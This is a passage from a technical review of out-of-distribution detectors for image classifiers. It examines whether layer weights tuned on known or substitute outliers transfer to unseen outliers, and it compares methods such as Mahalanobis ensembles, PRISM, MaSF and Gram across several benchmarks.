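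Lee and colleagues also ran the test on a two-score detector like that of Feinman and colleagues. On a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, its AUROC on an attack that takes many small steps was 96.8% when they fitted it to that attack, and 3.1% when they fitted it to the one-step attack. In the second case the detector still separated the images almost perfectly, but it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. The bottom row of the worked example shows the same pattern, which here comes from two scores on a real network.

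Anthony and Kamnitsas found the same problem with non-adversarial outliers in their X-ray experiment with squares and rings. Even a fixed set of outliers may need different weights when conditions change. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports a test with CIFAR-100 as ID data and LSUN scenes as outliers, with the same corruption applied to both. Random noise reduced the separation between them mostly in late layers, and blur mostly in early ones. Weights fitted on noisy images would therefore favour the early layers, which blur harms most. The paper's detector gives every layer equal weight because nobody knows the corruption beforehand.

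### The three-dataset test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a test that keeps the two roles of outliers apart. The usual evaluation uses two datasets, one for ID data and one for outliers. Their OD-test adds a third, so that the detector never sees the test outliers during tuning:

1. Train the underlying model on ID data only.
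2. Choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate held-out ID images from one outlier dataset.
3. Measure accuracy on new ID images and images from a different outlier dataset, counting the two groups equally, so that guessing scores 50%.
4. Repeat for every possible pair of outlier datasets and average the results.

The experiments used six image datasets as ID data, from handwritten digits to photographs of 96 × 96 pixels. Each had seven or eight outlier sets, which included the other image datasets and two kinds of random noise. That gives 46 pairs for the usual evaluation and 308 triplets for the OD-test. For each ID dataset, every outlier set serves as the test set equally often, so a lower average on the triplets must come from tuning on a different dataset rather than from harder test outliers.

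The clearest result came from a plain classifier trained to tell in-distribution images from the validation outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset, for both network types tested. In general, the more freedom a method had to adapt to the validation outliers, the more the two-dataset evaluation overstated its accuracy. The ranking of methods also changed, so a designer who relies on the usual evaluation could pick the wrong detector.

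The drop to 68% does not show how a feature ensemble would perform. Shafaei and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' detector, but they tested neither it nor any other method that combines Mahalanobis scores across layers. Their classifier could adjust millions of weights inside the network. A feature ensemble adjusts about five and keeps the Mahalanobis scores fixed, which should limit how far it can specialise. However, the two-layer example shows that having few weights does not guarantee this.

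Accuracy is also a stricter measure than AUROC here, because it depends on a threshold set with the validation outliers. Suppose a fixed score is normally distributed with variance 1, and two kinds of outlier raise its mean by 3 and by 1.5. If the designer sets the threshold midway between the ID data and the outliers under test, accuracy averages 85% over the two kinds. If the designer sets it for one kind and tests on the other, the average falls to 80%, even though the score ranks the images as before. Most multi-layer detectors set the threshold from ID data, which avoids this loss, so part of the gap that Shafaei and colleagues found would not apply to them.

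The choice of outliers for tuning matters even under the OD-test. Shafaei and colleagues advise designers to collect as many kinds of anomalies as they can and to choose a method that is unlikely to overfit to them. This fits the worked example, where the regression produced safe weights when tuned on an even mixture of outliers.

### Refitting the weights on each outlier set

Krumpl and colleagues, who developed PRISM, tested the feature ensemble's weights on three classification tasks: microscope images of tissue, video from keyhole surgery, and ImageNet. For each task, they fitted weights for the four blocks of a ResNet on one outlier set, tested them on all of the task's outlier sets, and then repeated this with another set for fitting.

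The weights varied greatly across outlier sets. Early blocks received the most weight for some of the medical shifts, such as those in the tissue images, middle blocks for others, such as those in the surgical video, and later blocks for ImageNet. The weights also differed within ImageNet, between two near-OOD sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that weights from one outlier set do not transfer reliably to others.

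The differences between tasks are weak support for this conclusion. Each task has its own network and ID data, and we wouldn't expect weights for a network trained on tissue slides to suit one trained on ImageNet. The difference between SSB-Hard and NINCO is much more relevant, because both sets test the same ImageNet classifier. Using one set instead of the other for validation would have produced a different detector.

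Detectors with different weights can still make similar decisions. If the scores from two layers have a correlation of 0.95, putting all the weight on either layer will rank most ID inputs in nearly the same order. Error rates on the outlier sets not used for fitting are therefore better evidence than the weights. Krumpl and colleagues average the error rates over all the test sets, including the one used for fitting, which obscures the difference between known and new outliers.

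### The gap between medical images and ImageNet

Krumpl and colleagues also compared the feature ensemble with 22 other detectors. MDSEns is the benchmark name for the ensemble, and MDS is the name for the version that uses only the last hidden layer. The table shows the average AUROC of MDSEns and MDS on each benchmark. The medical average covers tissue slides, surgical video and brain MRI, and the industrial average covers four tasks.

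| ID data | MDSEns | MDS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2% | 63.8% |
| ImageNet | 54.4% | 89.8% |
| Medical images | 98.4% | 83.5% |
| Industrial images | 93.8% | 95.3% |

MDSEns was the best detector on medical images but performed close to chance on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues say this is consistent with the sensitivity of weights fitted on outliers, and they advise treating the medical result with caution.

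How to interpret the gap depends on how Krumpl and colleagues fitted the weights. Lee and colleagues proposed fitting them on either real outliers or adversarial images, and if the adversarial version failed, we could infer little from that about the version fitted on real outliers. Krumpl and colleagues' supplement shows that they used real outliers. They used the validation splits that each benchmark provides, and they name MDSEns as the only detector in the comparison that needs real OOD validation data. The only other setting they searched for MDSEns was the size of the input perturbation.

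The ImageNet detector used weights fitted on real outliers chosen for the ImageNet benchmark, not on medical outliers, and it still failed. The gap therefore doesn't show how well weights transfer from one domain to another.

The failure also doesn't look like ordinary overfitting. An overfitted detector should do well on outliers like those used for tuning and badly on the rest, but on the ImageNet ResNet, MDSEns did worse than MDS on all seven test sets, including those in this table.

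| Outliers for ImageNet | MDSEns | MDS |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 43.2% | 70.4% |
| NINCO | 51.5% | 82.6% |
| Textures | 75.4% | 93.6% |
| OpenImage-O photographs | 56.3% | 92.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 54.7% | 99.8% |

If the ensemble uses the last block, as in Lee and colleagues' design, the regression could have put all the weight there and roughly matched MDS. A sound fit should do at least that well on the validation outliers. Unless those outliers were unlike all seven test sets, a poor match between validation and test outliers can't fully explain the result. The regression may have converged badly, or the early layers' scores may have been on such different scales that the penalty on large weights distorted the fit. The problem isn't limited to the ResNet, since the ensemble also trailed MDS by 42 points on one transformer trained on ImageNet and by 17 on another.

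On the medical tasks, however, most of MDSEns's lead over MDS could come from reading early layers at all, with a smaller part from tuning. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the benchmark from which Krumpl and colleagues took these tasks, lists an AUROC for MDSEns of 99.5% on near-OOD brain scans and 100% on far-OOD ones. MDSEns also reaches 100% when separating ordinary ID scans from scans that differ only in the scanner or imaging method used. The ensemble evidently responds to how the images were made as well as to what they show. Early layers are good at detecting such differences, and a detector can use them without any outliers. PRISM, which uses only ID data, averaged 94.9% on the same medical tasks.

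The CIFAR results are better evidence that tuning on the test outliers inflates published figures. Krumpl and colleagues tuned MDSEns once for each ID dataset, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned it again for every outlier set. With house numbers as outliers, Krumpl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 91.3% for CIFAR-10 and 83.4% for CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues had reported 99.1% and 98.4%. The two groups used ResNets of different depths, so we can't attribute the whole difference to tuning, but the 15-point fall on CIFAR-100 is similar to the 14-point fall that Lee and colleagues saw when they switched to adversarial images.

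The clearest sign of poor transfer in Krumpl and colleagues' results comes from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on the industrial benchmark. This table gives AUROC averaged over the four tasks.

| Outliers for the industrial tasks | MDSEns | MDS |
|---|---|---|
| Other food items (near-OOD) | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Industrial items that are not food (far-OOD) | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Ordinary photographs and textures | 74.8% | 98.9% |

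Here the ensemble beats the last layer on industrial outliers but is 24 points worse on ordinary photographs, which should be the easiest to detect. Overfitting would explain this pattern if the validation outliers were industrial images, which seems likely.

This may have happened because the ensemble ranked the photographs perfectly on three of the four tasks and in exactly the wrong order on the fourth. That would give an average AUROC of 75% and an average FPR95 of 25%. The ensemble's averages for photographs from ImageNet were 75.0% and 25.0%, and two other collections of photographs gave almost identical numbers. A large negative weight on one layer could produce such a reversal, as in the two-layer example. Krumpl and colleagues do not break the averages down by task, so this explanation is a guess, but it is hard to think of another that fits both numbers on all three collections.

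### When tuning on known outliers is reasonable

One reply to both charges is that some designers know what outliers to expect. A hospital may want to catch X-rays with pacemakers, or a food factory may have a list of the foreign objects that turn up on its conveyor belt. If the designer can collect representative examples, fitting layer weights to them is ordinary supervised learning, and performance on new examples of the same kind is the right figure to report. Krumpl and colleagues accept this, noting that ensembles like MDSEns can benefit from representative outliers but may become tied to them. They recommend a detector based on ID data when no such examples exist.

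The medical results hint at how much a detector can gain from tuning on known outliers. On near-OOD tissue slides, MDSEns had an AUROC of 90.6%, compared with 76.2% for PRISM. On near-OOD surgical video, MDSEns had 97.1% and PRISM had 85.4%. On brain scans, both were above 99%, and knowing some outliers made no difference. Because MDSEns and PRISM are different detectors, these comparisons measure the value of the outliers only roughly.

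A designer needs only a few known outliers if they are representative. In the worked example, 20 would be enough to estimate each layer's average shift to within about 0.22. If the designer overestimated the second layer's shift by that much, the AUROC on known outliers would fall by less than a tenth of a point, provided there were plenty of ID data to estimate the covariance. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 outliers, far more than it would take to set two weights. Getting a representative sample is much harder than getting a large enough one, because no test on the sample itself can reveal which kinds of outlier are missing.

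A designer who has real outliers could instead train a classifier on them directly. Shafaei and colleagues found that such a classifier was nearly perfect on the kind of outlier it was trained on. Learning only the layer weights might still be preferable because it would need fewer examples and might fail less badly on other kinds of outlier. Both advantages are plausible, but Shafaei and colleagues' experiments did not include a feature ensemble for comparison.

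A designer who expects mostly known outliers but wants some protection against others could run two detectors side by side. In the two-layer example, suppose the learned weights and the equal weights each get a threshold that flags 2.5% of ID inputs, and the system raises an alarm if either detector does. The system's false alarm rate is then at most 5%. It catches at least 93% of the known outliers, compared with 97% for the learned weights alone. It also catches at least 41% of the unseen outliers, compared with almost none for the learned weights alone and 53% for the equal weights alone.

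## Can substitute outliers make learned weights safe?

Substitute outliers let a designer fit layer weights without samples of the outliers that will occur in use. The weights then depend on which layers the substitutes disturb, and poorly chosen substitutes can make the detector worse than one with equal weights. Mixing several kinds of substitute lowers this risk, but pushes the weights towards a compromise that the designer might be able to set without fitting.

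### What each kind of substitute disturbs

Lee and colleagues' substitutes are ID images altered by a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss $\mathcal L$:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(x,y)\big)$$

The adversarial change looks like faint noise. It disturbs the early layers, which respond to fine pixel detail, and grows as it passes through the network until the predicted class changes. But it adds no new object, colour or large pattern, so the learned weights will probably favour shifts in pixel detail. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial images work better as substitutes for shrunken photographs than for house numbers. The size of $\varepsilon$ must also be chosen, and Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) point out in *Hyperparameter-Free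 Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* that Lee and colleagues don't discuss how to choose it.

Random noise probably disturbs nearly every layer, so it is too easy to detect to be informative. Many different sets of weights separate it perfectly from photographs, and the penalty on large weights then determines which set is chosen. With scrambled images, the learned weights depend on the size of the pieces. Shuffling single pixels destroys edges and textures, so the weights should favour early layers and the detection of changes in image quality. Rearranging large tiles keeps most edges and textures, and average pooling discards their positions, so the early layers' outputs barely change. Later layers respond to whole objects and change more, so the weights should favour them and the detection of new classes.

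Unrelated public datasets disturb late layers through their content and early layers through their image preparation, which can have a large effect. Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the widely used cropped versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN have a two-pixel black border. They tuned a feature ensemble for a CIFAR-10 DenseNet on each of eleven outlier sets in turn and tested it on house numbers. The average AUROC was 82.9% without the borders and 72.2% with them, although only two of the eleven sets had changed. If the other nine gave the same results both times, the border lowered AUROC by an average of about 59 points for those two sets.

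The best substitute also depends on which outliers the detector must find. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, Techapanurak and colleagues found that shrunken scene images or Gaussian noise gave the best settings for detecting shrunken TinyImageNet photographs, while handwritten digits or printed letters were best for detecting Fashion-MNIST clothes. Digits and clothes are both small grey shapes on black, so a good substitute may just be one whose image format resembles the target's.

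Another option is to synthesise outlier activations instead of images. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) does this to train a network, and finds that outliers synthesised in the last hidden layer work better than those synthesised one layer earlier. Such outliers are of little use for fitting layer weights, because an outlier synthesised at a late layer has no activations at the earlier ones.

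### Transfer between adversarial attacks

Lee and colleagues tested weights fitted to FGSM images on three other attacks, BIM, CW and DeepFool. BIM repeats the one-step FGSM attack in smaller steps, and CW searches for a small change by numerical optimisation. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with either Mahalanobis distance or local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as the layer score.

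| Attack | Mahalanobis, fitted to the same attack | Mahalanobis, fitted to FGSM | LID, fitted to the same attack | LID, fitted to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.6% | 98.9% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% | 88.5% | 71.9% |
| CW | 95.8% | 93.9% | 82.2% | 77.5% |

The weights transfer well to BIM, which is similar to FGSM, and badly to DeepFool, which stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake and so leaves a weaker signal to detect. Similarity between attacks explains only part of this, because on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the AUROC for DeepFool was 83.4% with either set of weights.

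How well substitute outliers work also depends on the layer score. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, fitting the weights to FGSM instead of BIM lowered the AUROC on BIM from 96.9% to 55.8% with LID, but only from 96.9% to 96.4% with Mahalanobis distances. This is a fairly easy test of substitutes, since every outlier in it is an adversarial version of an ID image.

### Weights from the wrong outliers, compared with equal weights

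Techapanurak and colleagues ran a harder test, similar to OD-test, in which they tuned the ensemble on one outlier dataset and tested it on the others. Each row of their detailed results must be a test set, although they describe it as the dataset used for tuning, because the untuned detector's figures match those for the same datasets in the ordinary evaluation.

This test has no version with equal weights, but *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) includes one for the same type of DenseNet. The table shows both sets of AUROC figures. The shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN have no black border.

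| ID data | Outliers | Tuned on the same outliers | Tuned on other outliers, average | Equal weights | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 98.9% | 93.0% | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 99.0% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN scenes | 99.0% | 93.3% | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.9% | 82.9% | 98.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 96.8% | 75.3% | 96.4% | 77.1% |
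| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 97.0% | 76.6% | 96.6% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN scenes | 97.0% | 75.2% | 96.5% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 96.5% | 68.9% | 89.9% | 77.4% |

Equal weights beat weights tuned on the wrong outliers in all eight rows, by 4 to 21 points. Tuning on the wrong outliers was also worse than using the highest class probability in seven of the eight. This is the best available evidence that substitute outliers can make detection worse, but the weights may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups trained their own networks and chose the size of the input nudge differently. On a Wide ResNet, tuning on other outliers lowered results by at most about 2 points in the same four tests with CIFAR-10 and about 10 with CIFAR-100, and the ensemble still beat the highest class probability.

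On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, an ensemble with equal weights detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 100%, while an ensemble tuned on other outliers averaged 68.8%, with a standard deviation of 40.9 points. So large a spread around that average means most of the individual results were close to 0% or 100%, so some of the tuned detectors ranked noise as more normal than photographs.

Equal weights aren't always safe either. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, Hsu and colleagues used equal weights and detected 43.3% of house-number images at a 5% false alarm rate, while Lee and colleagues reported 82.5% with tuned weights. Hsu and colleagues also trained a ResNet on photographs of 173 kinds of object and tested it on photographs of other kinds. Equal weights had an AUROC of 53.6%, barely above chance, while the highest class probability had 75.1%.

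### Does Outlier Exposure support fitting layer weights?

The best case for substitutes comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They train a classifier on its normal task and also on a large, varied collection of outliers, for which it should spread its probability evenly over the C classes:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1C\sum_{c}\log p_c(x')\Big]$$

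The trained network also gets better at detecting kinds of outlier that were not in its training data. The variety and realism of the training outliers matter. For example, ID images distorted with noise worked poorly.

This shows that substitutes can teach something general, but the procedure is very different from fitting layer weights. Hendrycks and colleagues adjust the whole network, which can develop new features that separate ID images from everything else. A feature ensemble keeps the network and its layer scores fixed and changes only how much each score counts, so reweighting won't help detect a kind of outlier that no layer responds to.

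Variety also works differently. If the substitutes include several types, with type $k$ making up a share $\pi_k$ and shifting the layer scores by $\delta_k$, the fitted weights are roughly

$$w\approx S^{-1}\sum_k\pi_k\,\delta_k$$

provided the types don't differ too much. The regression learns about the average outlier in the collection, and the designer sets that average by deciding how many images of each type to include. If the types disturb different layers, the average is fairly even and so are the weights. The designer could then have used equal weights from the start. Fitting adds something only if certain layers are useful, or useless, for nearly all types.

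*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) offers closer support. The study used public outlier data to choose which of 28 detectors to combine. For CIFAR-10, pairs of detectors that did well on the public data also tended to do well on the test outliers, so substitutes can help with a small choice among existing scores. But the study combined different detectors instead of weighting the layers of one detector. The public data for CIFAR-10 also come from the same family of shrunken ImageNet photographs as one of the near-OOD test sets.

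### Safeguards on the weights

Negative weights do the most damage when outliers change, so one safeguard is to forbid them. Another is to pull the weights towards equality by standardising the layer scores and adding a penalty $\lambda\sum_\ell(w_\ell-\bar w)^2$ to the regression loss, where $\bar w$ is the average weight. The usual penalty, $\lambda\sum_\ell w_\ell^2$, pulls the weights towards zero instead. As it gets stronger, the weights become proportional to the average shift of the known outliers at each layer, so a layer where those outliers don't shift the score ends up with no influence.

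The earlier two-layer example shows how much pulling the weights towards equality can help. Known outliers raise the first score by 3, and unseen outliers raise the second by 3. The table gives the AUROC for different mixtures of the learned weights (2, −1) and equal weights (1, 1).

| Share of equal weights in the mix | Weights | Known outliers | Unseen outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (2, −1) | 99% | 11% |
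| 25% | (1.75, −0.5) | 99% | 25% |
| 50% | (1.5, 0) | 98% | 50% |
| 75% | (1.25, 0.5) | 96% | 75% |
| 100% | (1, 1) | 89% | 89% |

Forbidding negative weights gives the middle row. Compared with the learned weights, a 75% pull loses about 4 points on the known outliers and gains 64 on the unseen ones. However, ordinary cross-validation on the known outliers would select no pull, because the top row is the best for them.

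A designer with several types of substitute outlier can choose how strongly to pull the weights toward equality by fitting them on all types but one, measuring AUROC on the type left out, and repeating this for every type. With both kinds of outlier from the example, this test gives 11% without a pull and 89% with equal weights. The test works only if the types are really different. Shrunken TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images share the same artefacts, so leaving out one of them while keeping the other two tests very little. Five types also give only five measurements, no matter how many images each contains.

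Mixing types in one regression can waste what the designer knows about each. The alternative is a separate detector for each type, with the allowed false alarms divided among them. In the two-layer example, a single regression on an even mixture learns equal weights. Two specialised detectors would have weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2), each with a threshold that flags 2.5% of ID inputs. Detection rates at a total false alarm rate of at most 5% are:

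| Detector | First score rises by 3 | Second score rises by 3 | Both rise by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression on the mixture | 53% | 53% | 97% |
| Two specialised detectors | 93% | 93% | 73% |

The specialised detectors are much better on the outlier types they specialise in and worse on an outlier that raises both scores. Anthony and Kamnitsas's four-branch X-ray system also uses separate thresholds at different depths, but it has no learned weights within a branch.

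No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested non-negative layer weights, weights pulled towards equality, or tuning a feature ensemble by leaving out one outlier type. The case for these safeguards therefore rests mostly on calculations like the ones above. The nearest recent result is Karmacharya and colleagues' finding that equal weights were competitive with several other schemes.

Novello and colleagues require that raising any one score never cancels an alarm, a rule related to non-negative weights. One of their detectors scores an input by the share of ID inputs that score no higher than it does on any of the chosen detectors, so it needs outliers only for choosing which detectors to combine. When that choice could use outliers from the test datasets, the combined detector had an AUROC of 89.3% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, compared with 86.6% for the best single detector.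 Both had 90.7% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. The rule was adopted as a natural requirement, so these figures don't measure its contribution.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) replaces substitute outliers with the detector's own incoming data. At each layer, the method keeps one average for inputs that look normal and one for inputs that look anomalous, and updates both with every batch. Mistaken labels could cause the two averages to switch, so the method regularly compares them with the classifier's most confident inputs and swaps them back if necessary. The main experiments use batches in which half the images are outliers, whereas a detector that receives one outlier in a thousand inputs would have far less to learn from.

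### What a paper has to disclose

A detection rate means little unless the reader knows which outliers influenced the detector. The main protocols differ on exactly this point.

| Protocol | Outliers used for tuning | Outliers used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, main results | 1,000 images from the test dataset | Other images from the same dataset |
| Hsu and colleagues | None | Eight datasets |
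| Techapanurak and colleagues, harder test | One dataset | Each of the other datasets |
| Zhang and colleagues | Held-out classes or images from one collection | That collection and several others |

Hsu and colleagues give every layer equal weight. They try six nudge sizes on ID images alone and keep the one that makes the nudged images look most normal. They print their results beside Lee and colleagues' tuned results, under separate labels, so readers can see how much difference access to the outliers made.

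*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) also uses separate datasets for tuning and testing. In one of its three use cases, it tunes on three randomly chosen outlier datasets and tests on the rest. In the other two, it tunes on each dataset in turn. It repeats every evaluation ten times with new samples, and for chest X-rays it tests the effect of using fewer tuning datasets.

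Zhang and colleagues require validation outliers to have different classes from the test outliers. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the validation outliers are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes, and for ImageNet they are 1,763 photographs from OpenImage-O. This prevents a detector from learning the test classes, but the rest of each collection is still used for testing. Results on TinyImageNet or OpenImage-O may therefore be better because the validation and test images come from the same source, which isn't the case for house numbers or textures.

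Krumpl and colleagues tuned their feature ensemble for ImageNet on this benchmark's validation data, and the ensemble did badly even on OpenImage-O. A mismatch between validation and test outliers is therefore unlikely to explain its failure on ImageNet.

Even specialists can disagree about who tuned on what. Zhang and colleagues list Hsu and colleagues among those who set their detectors on test samples, which contradicts Hsu and colleagues' own account. A paper that fits layer weights could prevent such confusion by reporting:

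- the source and preparation of every outlier that influenced a choice, including the choice of layers and nudge size
- whether the detector was the same for all test sets or tuned again for each
- the fitted weights with their signs, the scaling of the layer scores and the strength of any penalty
- results for each outlier set, with those that share a source with the validation outliers marked
- results for equal weights and for the last layer alone, with the same network and nudge size
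- how much the results change with a different set of validation outliers

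## Which methods work best without access to the test outliers?

No method of combining layers is best on every benchmark. MaSF, which combines p-values from every layer, gets the best results on an older benchmark of small images. PRISM, which models several layers jointly, ranks first in a 2026 comparison across natural, medical and industrial images. Most of PRISM's lead comes from medical images, and detectors that use only the end of the network do at least as well as PRISM at detecting new classes in ordinary photographs.

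### The older CIFAR and house-number benchmark

Haroush and colleagues compiled results for five detectors on the 18 tests they also used to design MaSF. Lee and colleagues introduced these tests in 2018. The Mahalanobis ensemble and ResFlow use layer weights tuned on adversarial images, while MaSF and the Gram-matrix detector use only ID data. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate. The last two columns separate the 12 tests whose outliers are shrunken TinyImageNet or LSUN photographs from the six whose outliers are house numbers or CIFAR-10 images.

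| Detector | Mean | Worst test | Shrunken photographs | Other outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 46.8% | 15.0% | 49.3% | 41.7% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 86.1% | 41.9% | 90.9% | 76.9% |
| ResFlow | 89.6% | 48.9% | 93.9% | 81.1% |
| Gram | 94.9% | 80.4% | 98.2% | 88.3% |
| MaSF | 96.4% | 83.7% | 98.3% | 92.6% |

The methods' worst results differ far more than their means. Both tuned detectors did worst when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the outliers were images of house numbers. Haroush and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few images to estimate large covariance matrices well. That can't be the main reason the ensemble detected only 41.9% of the house numbers, because Lee and colleagues detected 91.9% with the same kind of covariance estimate when they tuned on real house numbers instead of adversarial images.

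MaSF's lead over Gram is less secure. MaSF is ahead in 12 tests, Gram in five, and they tie in one. Two ResNet tests account for more than three-quarters of the difference in means, and on the DenseNet the two detectors are level on average. Their mean AUROCs are 99.0% and 98.9%.

### Do shrunken photographs flatter early layers?

Zhang and colleagues leave the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images out of their benchmark, citing Tack and colleagues (2020) and saying that obvious artefacts make detection trivial. The table partly supports this concern, since every detector did better on the shrunken photographs than on the other outliers. But the detectors rank in the same order on both, so the artefacts don't explain why MaSF and Gram beat the tuned ensembles.

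It is harder to tell whether the artefacts help early layers in particular. Haroush and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 DenseNet on several other outlier sets, including two more sets of scenes. These are the detection rates:

| Outliers | Highest class probability | Gram | MaSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, shrunken | 66.9% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 52.1% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
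| Places365 scenes | 52.9% | 72.2% | 64.1% |

Cropping the scenes instead of shrinking them lowers all three rates by 12 to 16 points. The class probability, which comes from the network's output, loses about as much as the multi-layer detectors do. On its own, this would suggest that the artefacts help every layer, but Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the widely used cropped images have a black border, which early layers could easily detect.

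MaSF leads the class probability by 32 points on shrunken LSUN scenes but by only 11 on Places365. Gram's lead on Places365 almost disappears when measured by AUROC, at 93.4% against 93.1%. The two collections show different places, so image preparation may not explain the whole change, but the older LSUN benchmark probably exaggerates how much early layers help with scenes.

### The 2026 comparison across three domains

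In September 2026, Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other detectors on ten classification tasks. The table gives mean AUROC. MDS++ is Müller and Hein's version of the single-layer detector MDS.

| Detector | Layers | Natural | Medical | Industrial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Output | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| MDS | One | 80.8% | 83.5% | 95.3% | 86.5% |
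| Gram | Many | 87.5% | 75.1% | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| MDS++ | One | 87.2% | 84.1% | 96.1% | 89.1% |
| PRISM | Several | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 93.9% |

These natural-image averages include CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the industrial ones come from a single network. The 93.5% given earlier for PRISM leaves out CIFAR and covers several networks.

Reading many layers doesn't guarantee a good result. Gram has almost the same mean as MDS, and it fails badly on surgical video. Its AUROC there is 14% on near-OOD images and 12% on far-OOD ones, which means it ranks most of those outliers as more normal than typical ID frames.

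PRISM's developers ran this comparison, so they had more opportunity to tune their own method than the others, although they limited the scope for tuning by using one configuration for every task. In their statistical test over 140 pairings of a classifier with an outlier set, PRISM had an average rank of 3.0, while Gram and MDS++ each had 6.3. The threshold for a significant difference was 2.1. The test treats the 140 results as independent, but many share a network or an outlier collection, so they provide weaker evidence than 140 independent results would.

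Three-quarters of PRISM's lead over MDS++ comes from the medical tasks, and nearly all of that comes from two of them. PRISM scored 92.6% on surgical video, compared with 71.7% for MDS++, and 92.0% on tissue slides, compared with 80.7%. Both methods scored above 99.8% on brain scans.

The averages also mix easy and hard outliers. The next table gives separate averages for near-OOD and far-OOD data, calculated from Krumpl and colleagues' detailed results.

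| ID data | Outliers | Highest class probability | MDS++ | Gram | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 88.1% | 83.7% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 74.1% | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.9% | 83.3% | 86.2% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet | Near | 72.5% | 80.9% | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet | Far | 81.5% | 92.3% | 87.2% | 94.3% |
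| Medical | Near | 53.5% | 73.1% | 65.2% | 87.2% |
| Medical | Far | 64.2% | 87.2% | 68.2% | 97.5% |
| Industrial | Near | 72.9% | 90.5% | 94.3% | 91.5% |
| Industrial | Far | 74.9% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

On natural images, PRISM is the best of the four methods on all three far-OOD groups but on only one of the three near-OOD groups. On that near-OOD group, a nearest-neighbour detector that uses only the last hidden layer scored higher, at 90.8%.

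Krumpl and colleagues also added a third group, extreme-OOD, to the natural and medical benchmarks, which don't define one. For the CIFAR classifiers, it consists of tissue slides and industrial images. Without this group, PRISM's lead over MDS++ falls from 3.2 points to 0.8 on natural images but rises from 10.8 points to 12.2 on medical images.

Which method works best also depends on the network. On industrial images, PRISM beat MDS++ by 0.4 points with a ResNet but by 8.5 points with a compact transformer (94.7% versus 86.1%). Gram had the highest AUROC of all 23 detectors on the ResNet and on ConvNeXt, but it trailed PRISM by 6 points on the transformer.

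### Where the benchmarks disagree

Zhang and colleagues' own tables are much less favourable to multi-layer detectors. They list Gram and MDSEns below the highest class probability on both near- and far-OOD data for all four of their ID datasets. PRISM did not exist when they ran their tests. The AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 show how far they are from Krumpl and colleagues':

| Detector | Near, Zhang | Near, Krumpl | Far, Zhang | Far, Krumpl |
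|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| MDS | 84.2% | 84.2% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| MDSEns | 60.4% | 85.5% | 73.9% | 90.8% |
| Gram | 58.7% | 83.7% | 71.7% | 93.8% |

The two groups agree almost exactly on the detectors that read one layer or the output, but differ by 17 to 25 points on those that read many layers. Krumpl and colleagues used the trained networks that the benchmark supplies, so the difference probably comes from how each group implemented the multi-layer detectors, though the cause is unclear. Haroush and colleagues reproduced Gram on a DenseNet and got an AUROC of 93.4% on Places365, which favours the higher figures for Gram. In both sets of figures, neither Gram nor MDSEns beats the highest class probability on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

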